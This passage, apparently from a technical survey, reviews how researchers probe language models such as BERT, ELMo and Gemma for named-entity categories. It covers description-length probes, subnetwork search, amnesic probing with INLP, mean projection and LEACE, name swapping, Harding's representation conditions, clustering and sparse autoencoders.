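After training on all 400 names, the probes on the two models might reach the same test accuracy, but the code length would still be shorter for model A because its probe needed fewer examples. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the results from the two codes mostly agreed.

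Their clearest result comes from probing ELMo's word vectors for part-of-speech tags. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. Yet the online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The probe could learn both tasks, but the real one took much less effort. Across ten probe designs for these vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

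Description length helped much less for named entities. Like Tenney and colleagues, Voita and Titov used OntoNotes to compare ELMo with a copy that had random weights above its word vectors.

| Hidden states | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 92.3 | 40 |
| First layer, random weights | 93.5 | 35 |
| First layer, trained weights | 95.0 | 27 |
| Second layer, random weights | 93.6 | 35 |
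| Second layer, trained weights | 95.3 | 26 |

On the first layer, the code for the random network is about 30% longer than the code for the trained one. The random network's error rate is also 30% higher, at 6.5% against 5.0%. On the second layer, both differences are about 35%. Comparing error rates instead of accuracy would therefore have led to the same conclusion without measuring code length.

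Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description-length probes are inherently better than ordinary ones. They removed the test items that a probe could label from memory and rescored ordinary probes on BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. In both NER corpora, accuracy fell more for networks with random weights than for trained ones. On this account, random networks score well mainly because the test sets are easy to memorise.

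The method is still used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents it as a solution to the ambiguity of probe accuracy, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends considering it alongside simple probes and random baselines.

### Searching for a subnetwork

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, remove parts of the model instead of training a flexible classifier on top. They keep BERT's weights fixed and train switches that can each set a group of weights to zero. A penalty during training favors switching off as much as possible. In their main experiments, the groups correspond to neurons, which gives about 55,000 switches. A linear layer then turns the final vectors into tags, so the method still trains a small classifier. The comparison probe has a full hidden layer and over a million weights.

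Each method was run on three versions of BERT-base: the trained model, a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above them, and a copy with random weights throughout. The table gives F1 for full NER on CoNLL-2003, with fine-tuning included for reference.

| Method | Trained BERT | Random weights above the word vectors | Random weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
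| Subnetwork search | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

A good method should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones. The ordinary probe still scored 53 on the fully random network, so it can learn a good deal of NER from its labels. The subnetwork search scored only 31 on that network, but slightly outscored the probe on the trained model. The gap between the trained and fully random models is 57 points for the search and 32 for the probe.

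With trained word vectors, however, the two methods score almost the same on the random network, nearly 70, so much of the final score depends on the word vectors. Training BERT's layers adds about 20 points for the search and 15 for the probe.

Switching off neurons also creates a network that computes something different from the original. Cao and colleagues cite work in which researchers taught an image classifier new tasks just by masking its weights. A successful subnetwork therefore shows that masking can turn BERT into an entity recogniser, but not that BERT works out entity categories when all its neurons are active.

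### Which baselines to report

No single comparison covers every way in which a probe could succeed by itself. An NER study should report at least these five, using the same probe, training sentences and scoring throughout:

| Baseline | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same model with random weights | The probe learned the categories from words that an untrained network had mixed together |
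| The model's embedding layer | The word alone gives the category away |
| Static word vectors from another source | Any good record of how people use a word would do |
| A control task | The probe can memorise a label for each name |
| Smaller amounts of training data | The probe needed many labels to construct the categories |

Researchers who use a random-weights baseline need to state what they randomised. On OntoNotes names, probes scored about 94% on a randomised ELMo that kept its word vectors, and 30–36% on a fully randomised GPT-2. The models and probes also differed in other ways, but Cao and colleagues' results show that keeping the word vectors makes a large difference by itself.

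Subtracting the embedding layer's score can understate what the higher layers contribute. Suppose a layer encoded only the exceptions to words' usual labels, such as when "Washington" is a person. A probe on that layer would score worse than one on the word vectors, even though the layer contains exactly what the word vectors lack. Conditional probing avoids this by training one probe on the word vector and hidden state together, and another on the word vector with zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference between their scores is what the hidden state adds. For NER on ELMo, this method raised the first layer's contribution only from 0.24 to 0.25 bits, and the second's from 0.23 to 0.24.

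Static vectors such as fastText complement the embedding layer as a baseline because they come from a separate system. They can also encode facts about individual entities, so they can serve as a baseline for more than categories. Control task results should include the ceiling, which is the share of test names that occur in the training data.

Small differences between probe scores also need to be checked with repeated runs. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed of their part-of-speech probe, ELMo's first layer scored higher than the second in one run (97.48 to 97.31) and lower in another (97.38 to 97.48).

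The amount of data used to train the probe can change the conclusion. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained networks nearly matched trained ones on part-of-speech tags when the probes had all the labelled data, but were clearly behind when the probes had less. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on roughly 1%, 10% and 100% of their sentences. An NER study could do the same, which would provide most of what is needed to calculate an online code length.

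## Does the model use the entity information that a probe finds?

A probe can beat every baseline and still find information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone navigating the city uses only the information about the streets. Similarly, a probe may predict "person" from the hidden state at "Ekeus" even if no later layer uses that information.

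To find out whether the model uses a category, researchers change the hidden states and measure the effect on the output. If BERT gets worse at filling in missing words after researchers erase entity categories, its predictions depended on something that the erasure removed. It is harder to show that they depended on the category rather than on other information removed with it.

### How amnesic probing works

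Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used linear probes to decide what to erase. If a probe has the weights *w*, the matrix that erases its direction is

$$P = I - \frac{ww^{\top}}{w^{\top}w}$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the fraction picks out the part of a hidden state that lies along *w*. Multiplying a hidden state *h* by *P* therefore removes only that part, so the probe's weighted sum for the result is always zero.

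Suppose that hidden states have only two components. The average state is (2, 1) for people's names and (1, −2) for places, and a probe with the weights (3, 4) gives these averages scores of 10 and −5. Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

The projection moves the average person to (0.8, −0.6) and the average place to (1.6, −1.2). The old probe now gives both averages a score of zero. But they still differ, so a new probe with different weights may be able to separate people from places.

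Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the step, using an algorithm called iterative null-space projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project every hidden state onto the probe's null space, which contains the vectors for which all its weighted sums are zero.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states and project again.
4. Stop when the latest probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always choosing the most common label.
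5. Pass the projected states to the model's output layer and measure how often it predicts the correct word.

Repeating the projection can remove too much information. In the two-dimensional example, a second projection in a new direction would move every state to (0, 0) and destroy all the information in it. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, but each round removes one direction per label, which means 19 directions per round for OntoNotes, with its 18 categories and "outside".

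### What happened when BERT lost entity categories

Elazar and colleagues tested a BERT-base model that converts all text to lower case. In one version, BERT received the complete sentence and its output layer only had to reproduce each word. In the other, a mask token replaced the word and BERT had to infer it from the context, as it does in training. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly. "Part of speech" refers to a coarse set of 12 tags.

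| | Entity category, word visible | Entity category, word masked | Part of speech, word visible | Part of speech, word masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 94.0 | 57.7 | 94.1 | 57.0 |
| After erasing the property | 83.1 | 48.4 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| After erasing random directions | 92.6 | 56.9 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| After erasing the property and supplying the correct labels | 96.1 | 60.4 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
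| Directions erased | 133 | 95 | 264 | 240 |

Erasing any direction loses some information and could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to names, so random directions serve as a control. Erasing 133 of them lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 10.9 for the directions that the entity probes had found.

Another control tests whether the erasure removed too much. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label as 32 extra numbers per word and retrained the output layer. They call this a selectivity control, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure for probes. If the erasure had destroyed much besides entity categories, the labels alone should not have repaired the damage. Accuracy rose above its original level for both properties.

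That result is a little less reassuring than it looks, because adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by three to four points even without erasure. The fair target for names with the word visible is therefore about 97 or 98, not 94. Elazar and colleagues also concede that the retrained layer may use the labels to make up for losing unrelated information.

The paper concludes that both entity categories and parts of speech are important for word prediction. The larger drop for parts of speech doesn't mean that BERT relies on them more, because INLP removed about twice as many directions for parts of speech as for entity categories with the word visible, and two and a half times as many with it masked. Every word also has a part of speech, whereas 86% of the tokens in the OntoNotes data have no entity category.

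This last figure suggests that much of the effect came from the difference between names and other words. With the word masked, erasing entity categories lowered accuracy by 9.3 points across all tokens. If BERT had originally predicted entity tokens with the same 58% accuracy as other words, getting every one of them wrong would have lowered overall accuracy by only 8 points. Names are probably harder to predict than most words, so some of the loss must have come from errors on ordinary words.

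Such errors would occur if BERT could no longer distinguish gaps that need a name from gaps that need a word like "the". When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, BERT made similar errors, predicting "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of". BERT may also use the distinction between people and places, but a total for all words can't show whether it does.

The clearest evidence that a model may not use information that a probe finds comes from grammar. A linear probe on BERT's last layer could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions when the word was visible. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in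 earlier layers, since erasing them at some middle layers lowered its accuracy when the word was masked.

The effect of erasing entity categories also depended on the layer. Performance fell most at layer 4 when the word was masked, and at layer 11, by 31 points, when it was visible. Later layers sometimes recovered the erased property, which is possible because INLP removes only what a linear probe can find.

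### Erasing less

A simpler method, mean projection, removes the direction along which the category averages differ. It needs no probe and only one round. In the two-dimensional example, the difference between the average person, (2, 1), and the average place, (1, −2), is (1, 3). Projecting out that direction moves both averages to (1.5, −0.5). With several categories, the method removes one direction for each, pointing from the average of all other states to the average for that category.

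LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also works in a single step. It provably removes all linear information about a property but takes more computation.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy with the word visible, which was 94.1 before erasure. The fine tags are a more detailed set of 45 parts of speech.

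| Method | Coarse tags erased | Random directions | Fine tags erased | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 73.0 | 90.2 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 86.9 | 94.1 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 90.2 | 94.0 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

For the fine tags, INLP made 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, and erasing the same number of random directions did even more harm. This result therefore can't show that BERT uses fine tags, although Elazar and colleagues had found that erasing the tags did much more harm than erasing random directions, with scores of 12 and 56 respectively. With mean projection and LEACE, which removed only 45 directions, erasing the tags again did more harm than erasing random directions.

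The conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech still holds, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing coarse tags caused a drop of 32 points in the original study, compared with 7 using mean projection and 4 using LEACE. All three methods brought probe accuracy close to or below the level of always guessing the most common tag, so mean projection and LEACE also erased what a linear probe could find. Most of the original drop probably happened because INLP damaged information unrelated to parts of speech. But some of it may have happened because INLP also destroyed non-linear information about parts of speech that BERT uses.

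Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not test named entities. The original data was unavailable, and they expected little from the task because, they said, INLP had given no clear results on it. That is true of phrase boundaries, but for names the original study reported a drop of 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 for random directions.

The test would be worth running because most of the 9.4-point gap between targeted and random erasure for names might disappear. For coarse parts of speech, the gap shrank from 28 points in the original study to 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. If the gap for names shrank in proportion, only about 1 to 2.5 points would remain.

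Even the better methods are compared with a weak control, which is to remove a random direction. This barely changes a hidden state, because little of the state lies along that direction. For coarse tags with the word masked, the average cosine similarity between the changed and original states was 0.88 after mean projection and 0.99 after random erasure, where 1 means that the vector's direction is unchanged. Mean projection therefore changed the states much more, and some of its effect may come from the size of the change.

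*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) avoids this problem in experiments on how a model selects its output language. It uses steering, which adds a direction to a hidden state instead of removing one, and scales the random vectors to change the state as much as the targeted ones do. An erasure study of names could also match the size of its random and targeted changes.

Null-space projection can also help locate the information that a model uses. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applies it to stories in which objects are put into and taken out of boxes. It projects out a probe's directions at the object's token or the box's token, one layer at a time, and then lets the model continue the text. Intervening at the box's token failed to reverse an object's removal. The paper concludes that the removal signal that models use is attached to the object and applies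 wherever the object is, which explains why models may treat a removed object as gone from every box.

### Swapping the names in news stories

Researchers can also change the text. In *Probing the representations of named entities in Transformer-based Language Models*, Schouten, Bloem and Vossen (2022) combined name replacement with NER probes on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They collected 106,167 news articles and fine-tuned the model to sort them into 12 topics, such as homicide or sport, and to predict masked words.

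The model might make a wrong prediction after a swap because the new name suggests another topic, or because the resulting text is unusual. To distinguish these causes, Schouten and colleagues fine-tuned seven copies of the model from different random seeds and measured how much their predictions disagreed. The copies should disagree more if the unusual text caused the errors than if the new name did. The table gives the topic results.

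| Replacement for each name | Accuracy | Disagreement between copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | Not stated |
| Random tokens | 78.4 | 0.150 |
| A random name | 76.0 | 0.107 |
| A random name of the same category | 75.4 | 0.098 |

Random names lowered accuracy more than random tokens did, although the sentences stayed more natural, and the seven copies disagreed less. Schouten and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses names to choose a topic. For example, a story about a match might move from sport to politics if a senator's name replaced a footballer's.

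Replacing one person's name with another's did as much harm as replacing it with the name of a place, so the model can't have relied only on each name's category. The harm tended to be greater when the new name usually appeared in stories on other topics. Schouten and colleagues found no new evidence that the model used category at all. However, they had only the four CoNLL-2003 categories, and a finer one such as "footballer" might have explained more.

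The masked-word results were inconclusive. Random names did less harm than random tokens. They did more harm than mask tokens, but disagreement between the copies also rose, from 0.098 to 0.147, so confusion could explain the difference. NER probes scored higher after fine-tuning on masked words, which suggests that identifying names helps with that task. However, Schouten and colleagues count this only as evidence that the model identifies names.

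This is consistent with the amnesic results. A random name is still recognizable as a name, but erasing entity categories removes that information too. A model that relied mainly on whether a word was a name would perform worse after erasure but still do fairly well after swaps.

Schouten and colleagues also trained topic classifiers from scratch, without DistilBERT's pre-training. NER probes on these models reached an F1 of at most about 20, compared with at least 65 on the pre-trained ones. Yet replacing names with random ones lowered the from-scratch models' classification accuracy from 84.1 to 70.4. A low NER score therefore doesn't show that a model doesn't use names. The model may have learned which topics go with each name without sorting the names into people, places and organisations.

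### Can researchers just ask the model?

Zhao and colleagues found an even wider gap between probing and prompting on CoNLL-2003 for T5-large, which has both an encoder and a left-to-right decoder, than for BERT-base. T5-large scored an F1 of 97 with the probe and 5 with the prompt, although the missing "not a name" option exaggerates this gap too.

Their other two tasks don't have this flaw. In one, BERT-base had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It was right 65% of the time with the probe and 50% with the prompt, which is chance. The other was a set of analogies with four options, where it scored 51% with the probe and 25% with the prompt, also chance.

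But the probes did some of the computation. For word meanings, each probe received the word's vectors from both sentences and the difference between them. BERT could hold a separate vector for each use of "bank" without comparing the two. In that case, only the probe computed the answer, so the gap doesn't show that the model had the answer and failed to output it.

A wrong answer is also evidence about only one possible use of the information. A model might fail to say that "Ekeus" is a person and still use that category to choose "he" over "it" later in the text. A right answer could come from a different part of the network than the hidden state that the researcher probed. To find out whether the answer depends on that state, a researcher would have to erase the category from it and check whether the answer changed.

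### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property:

1. **Information:** the states carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** a state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

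Misrepresentation is meant to explain a model's failures. In Harding's example, a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A model can misrepresent a name in the same way. Suppose a left-to-right model continues "My friend Paris blamed", where Paris is a person, and gives "itself" a higher probability than "herself" and "himself" combined. One explanation is that its hidden state at "Paris" wrongly represents the name as a place.

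The information condition applies to the whole pattern of hidden states, so a researcher would first train probes on many names and check that the probes predict the category in new sentences. If the probes couldn't, the model wouldn't represent the category in those states, so it couldn't misrepresent it there either.

To test whether the model uses an entity's category, a researcher would take sentences that the model handles correctly, such as "My friend Alice blamed", and make the category at "Alice" less certain. Harding requires this change to register on every plausible probe for the category, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode it. The change must also leave other properties unchanged and make the output worse in an expected way. In this example, "herself" should lose probability to "itself". If an unrelated word became the most likely instead, the intervention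 had probably damaged something else.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher would change the state at "Paris" until the probes predicted "person", again without changing other properties. If "herself" or "himself" then became more likely than "itself", the original state had misrepresented Paris as a place. The table compares this case with others that could look similar.

| Probe's label for "Paris" | Model's continuation | Effect of changing the label to "person" | Likely explanation |
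|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "itself" | "herself" or "himself" becomes more likely | The state misrepresented Paris as a place |
| Place | "itself" | None | The error comes from elsewhere, or the model doesn't use what the probe found |
| Place | "herself" | No correction needed | The probe is wrong, or the model relies on other information |
| Person | "itself" | No correction possible | The category is right, but later layers fail to use it |

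A probe's mistake is therefore not automatically the model's mistake.

It is difficult to change only the category. People usually have a gender and places don't, so turning "place" into "person" may also add information about gender. Harding suggests choosing a limited set of other properties and penalising any change in what probes predict for them. If two properties still can't be separated, it may be indeterminate which one the state represents.

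Replacing the state at "Paris" with the one at "Alice" from the same sentence would be simpler, but it would change the identity of the person as well as the category, and it depends on the model representing Alice correctly.

By these standards, the evidence for entity categories is incomplete. Probes easily meet the information condition. Amnesic probing gives some evidence that the model uses the information, but Harding points out that INLP uses only linear probes and can disturb other properties whose directions overlap with the erased ones. INLP also tries to remove all linear information when reducing it would be enough. Neither Elazar and colleagues nor Schouten and colleagues tried to correct the model's misclassification of a name.

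Yetman accepts the conditions of information and use but rejects the misrepresentation condition. A map of Toronto that is correct only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them, and a perfect map will mislead someone who holds it upside down, so a map's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether the driver succeeds. Harding doesn't claim that the three conditions define representation, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems. Whatever the definition, correcting an error has an advantage over erasure as a test, because many kinds of damage can make a model's output worse, but few accidental changes would turn "itself" into "herself".

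Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city, and a representation of Paris as a person should likewise affect pronouns, verbs and answers to questions. One successful intervention doesn't guarantee these wider effects. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) steered a model along a direction that made it answer "yes" more often in simple contexts. The effect was similar in an empty prompt and a long conversation for questions about consciousness, but it reversed in the long conversation for questions about chakras. A correction to "Paris" that works in one short sentence could also fail, or have the opposite effect, in a long conversation.

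## Is an entity category stored in neurons, directions or clusters?

Even if BERT uses the distinction between people and places to predict words, erasure experiments don't show how its hidden states represent that distinction. A single neuron (one component of the hidden state) could take high values for people and low values for everything else. The distinction could also be a direction, which combines many neurons in fixed proportions. Or the states for people could form one or more clusters. A linear probe can score well in all three cases, and its weights are less useful than one might expect for telling which case holds.

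### What a probe's weights can locate

Picking the largest weight in a probe's row for "person" can mislead a search for a "person" neuron. Suppose neuron 1 depends on both the topic of the story and the category, while neuron 2 depends only on the topic.

| Name | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a sports story | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Person in a political story | −2 | −3 | 1 |
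| Place in a sports story | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Place in a political story | −4 | −3 | −1 |

A probe with a weight of 1 for neuron 1 and −1 for neuron 2 labels all four names correctly. The weights are equally large, yet neuron 2 has the same values for people as for places. Neuron 2 helps only by cancelling the topic's effect on neuron 1. With neuron 1 alone, no cut-off labels more than three of the four names correctly.

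A neuron can also have a small weight even though it carries information about the entity category. If two neurons always have identical values, a probe can put all its weight on either one, or divide it between them, without changing its predictions. The size of a weight also depends on the neuron's scale, because a neuron with values ten times larger needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect.

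In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) rank neurons without using a probe's weights. They take a neuron's average value over the words in a concept and subtract its average over a random set of words. The same calculation for people and places in the table gives 2 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, which ranks them correctly. But a neuron that responds to capital letters would also rank high for "person", because most random words aren't capitalized.

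The example also contains two candidates for "the person direction". One is (1, −1), which measures the category by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1. The other is (2, 0), which turns a place into a person within the same kind of story when added to the activations. The probe's weights give only the first. With softmax, a single row of the weight matrix *W* isn't unique, because adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between rows affect the probabilities.

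The number of directions researchers erase depends on the erasure method, so it doesn't show how many the model uses. Elazar and colleagues erased 133 directions for entity categories, whereas the LEACE method needs to erase at most one per label.

The weights also cannot show how many clusters there are, because they describe only the boundaries between labels. To count the clusters, researchers have to examine the states without using the labels.

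### Clustering BERT's states

Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT-base's hidden states using about 210,000 words from news stories published in 2018. They left out function words, very frequent words and words that occurred only once, then recorded the hidden state for each remaining word at every layer. Their algorithm starts with each state in its own cluster, repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters, and stops when 1,000 clusters remain.

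Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences their words came from. They judged 243 (87%) meaningful and used 174 different labels. Many clusters were narrower than any NER category, such as places in Germany, cities and counties in California, or German surnames. BERT's states also separated decimal numbers in percentages from decimal numbers in sums of money.

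Other clusters mixed meaning with spelling or position. One contained counties with names ending in "-shire", and another contained people's names that began sentences. Dalvi and colleagues also checked all 1,000 clusters automatically, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words shared a property, and 229 matched a capitalisation pattern. Clusters based on shared strings of letters were most common in the word vectors without context and became rarer in higher layers, while clusters based on capitals became more common.

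A name's usual associations could also outweigh the sentence around it. When "Musa" appeared in a list of footballers booked by a referee, BERT's state for the name fell into a cluster of Arab names, although nothing in the sentence gave the player's origin.

The clusters were narrow partly because of how many the researchers chose to keep. With 210,000 states in 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 210 states. If a tenth of the words were people's names, they would fill about 100 clusters of average size, so "person" was unlikely to appear as a single cluster.

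The order in which clusters merge is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on where the algorithm stops. Annotators paired each of 187 clusters with the one it would merge with next, and judged that 142 of the pairs (76%) made a meaningful larger group. BERT's states therefore seem to form broad groups that contain the narrow ones. The most direct evidence for a "person" cluster would be that all the people's names merge with each other before any of them merge with places, but the paper doesn't report whether this happens.

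A set of directions can also pick out clusters, so the two are not strict alternatives. To label new words, Dalvi and colleagues first assigned each one to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this worked badly because the clusters had irregular shapes. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that learns a direction for each cluster, did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data.

They also needed 74 neurons to detect "person" but only 19 to detect a cluster of Muslim names, and they take the smaller number as a sign of specialised neurons. However, the Muslim-name dataset had 2,748 occurrences of just 106 names, which they divided at random between training and test data. Nearly every test name must have appeared in training, so detecting the cluster may only have required recognising 106 words.

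### Labelling 39,000 clusters with ChatGPT

Human annotators can examine only a few hundred clusters, so Mousi and colleagues used ChatGPT to label 39,000. They divided the states at each layer of five models, BERT and four similar ones, into 600 clusters and asked ChatGPT for a short label for the list of words in each cluster.

Three people checked ChatGPT's labels for 269 clusters that Dalvi's team had already labelled. By majority vote, they accepted 244 labels (91%), though they considered about a quarter of those imprecise. They preferred ChatGPT's label to the human one in 82 cases, preferred the human one in 58, and judged the two equivalent in 121.

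ChatGPT described 1% of the clusters in terms of spelling or form, compared with 17% for the human annotators. It labelled a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles", for example. ChatGPT received the words without their sentences, and the standard prompt tended to produce labels based on meaning. The 39,000 labels therefore probably understate the role of spelling, and a cluster labelled as Spanish names might have formed partly because the names have typical Spanish endings.

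Mousi and colleagues then trained linear probes for some of the narrow categories. For "Spanish Male Names", accuracy was 96% on ALBERT and 94% on XLNet, two of the five models. For "Locations in New York City", it was 95% and 92%. The probes were likely to have some success because the labels came from clusters of hidden states. But if probes can decode "Spanish male name" about as easily as "person", a high score for "person" doesn't show that the broader category has any special status in the model.

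*Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, 2021) tested whether models represent which narrow categories belong to which broader ones. It used WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy in which a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. A probe received the vectors for two words and predicted whether one was a kind of the other. With a hidden layer in the probe, F1 was 82 for BERT-base and 77 for Word2Vec, which gives each word a fixed vector. Most models did worse on more specific concepts.

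Linear methods failed to recover the hierarchy, and Aspillaga and colleagues infer that models don't encode meaning linearly. Their conclusion doesn't follow for entity categories, because linear probes regularly succeed at reading a category from a single vector. Their task is harder because it compares two vectors.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

In Dalvi's method each state belongs to exactly one cluster at the level where merging stops, but a name can be German, a surname and the first word of its sentence at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows for such overlaps by rewriting each hidden state *h* as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A basic version computes

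$$a = \max(0,\; Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Va + c$$

Each entry of *a* is the activation of one feature, and $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's attempt to reconstruct *h* from those activations. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activation, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Another version, Top-K, keeps only the *k* largest activations.

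A sparse autoencoder feature, like a linear probe, starts with a weighted sum, so it is a direction with a cut-off. The states that exceed the cut-off form a region. Unlike the probe, the autoencoder is trained without labels. In one example from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), the feature that "Chicago" activates most strongly also responds to Toronto, Atlanta, Mumbai and Denver. That feature is close to "large city", which is narrower than CoNLL-2003's "location".

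Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE features with the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024. For each neuron or feature, they estimated the distribution of its values within each category, then scored how far apart the distributions were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On an NER dataset, the average score was 0.31 for neurons, 0.58 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.62 for one with about 65,000.

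Single neurons are thus poor candidates for storing entity categories in this model, but the scores don't show that any SAE feature represents "person". A feature gets a perfect score of 1 if it activates for only one category, so a feature that responded only to one footballer's name would score 1 even though it missed every other person.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one category at a time while preserving the others. When they reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the target category, editing SAE features was more selective than editing neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the relevant features or neurons off completely, editing SAE features was more selective in only 19 of 40, which suggests that a feature associated with one category also carries information about others.

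### How to match a feature with a category

Precision can show whether a feature is pure, and recall can show whether it covers a category. Suppose, in another invented example, that a text contains 1,000 names of people among many other words, and a researcher treats each activation of a feature as a prediction of "person".

| Feature | Active on | People among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
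| Footballers | 120 words | 120 | 100% | 12% | 21% |
| Names of any kind | 2,000 words | 950 | 48% | 95% | 63% |
| People, with gaps | 900 words | 850 | 94% | 85% | 89% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give a mathematical account of such matches. They treat a concept as the set of examples it applies to, and a feature as the set of examples that activate it. They define three increasingly strict ways for the two to correspond:

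- **Detection:** the feature activates on every example of the concept, whatever else it activates on. This amounts to a recall of 100%.
- **Separation:** it also stays inactive on every other example in the data, so precision is 100% too.
- **Approximation:** the region of hidden-state space that activates the feature fits the concept closely, even where the data contains no examples.

An ordinary test set measures separation. Approximation is closer to what a general concept of a person would need, because it restricts how the feature responds to names unlike those in the data.

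Their framework also defines two common ways for a match to fail. In feature splitting, several narrow features with little overlap replace a broad one. A "person" feature might split into features for footballers, politicians and musicians, which have good recall only when counted together. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of its own cases because a narrower feature activates instead. The last feature in the table would be an example if most of the 150 people it missed were footballers who activated only the footballer feature. Absorption can happen because the training penalty discourages activating both features when one is enough to reconstruct the state.

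Zhang and colleagues prove that one feature of the basic kind can separate a concept only if a flat boundary puts all its examples on one side and everything else on the other. Several features can separate more concepts if a researcher counts only the examples that activate all of them, because each feature can exclude different examples that don't belong. But even this fails if the state of an example outside the concept is a weighted average of the states of examples in it.

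In a two-dimensional test with artificial data, combining seven features raised F1 for a surrounded concept from 0.41 to 0.89. These combinations work by elimination, so they are less suited to a category made up of many separate narrow groups. For that kind of category, a researcher would accept an example that activates any one of the features.

The study's language-model experiment tested 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on concepts such as "starts with b". For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most selective feature that activated on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. This feature came close to matching the concept in only 5% of the combinations of SAE and letter. The feature for "b" also activated on "getBean" and "listBox", so the SAEs seemed to have learned something more like "this letter is near the start". In one SAE, the feature for "s" did not activate on 682 tokens that began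 with "s", and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead.

Initial letters are simpler than entity categories, so the 5% doesn't directly apply to entity categories. The same experiment also included a label-free search for broader and narrower features, some of which resemble entity types. For example, features for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. When the broader feature was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs in a held-out test consisted of a category and one of its members or subtypes. But 87% of narrow features fell under a much less specific feature.

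### Do SAE features make better probes?

If SAE features correspond closely to the categories people use, they should be good inputs for a probe, especially when labels are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Some of the tasks concern names, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with probes that used the hidden states directly, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

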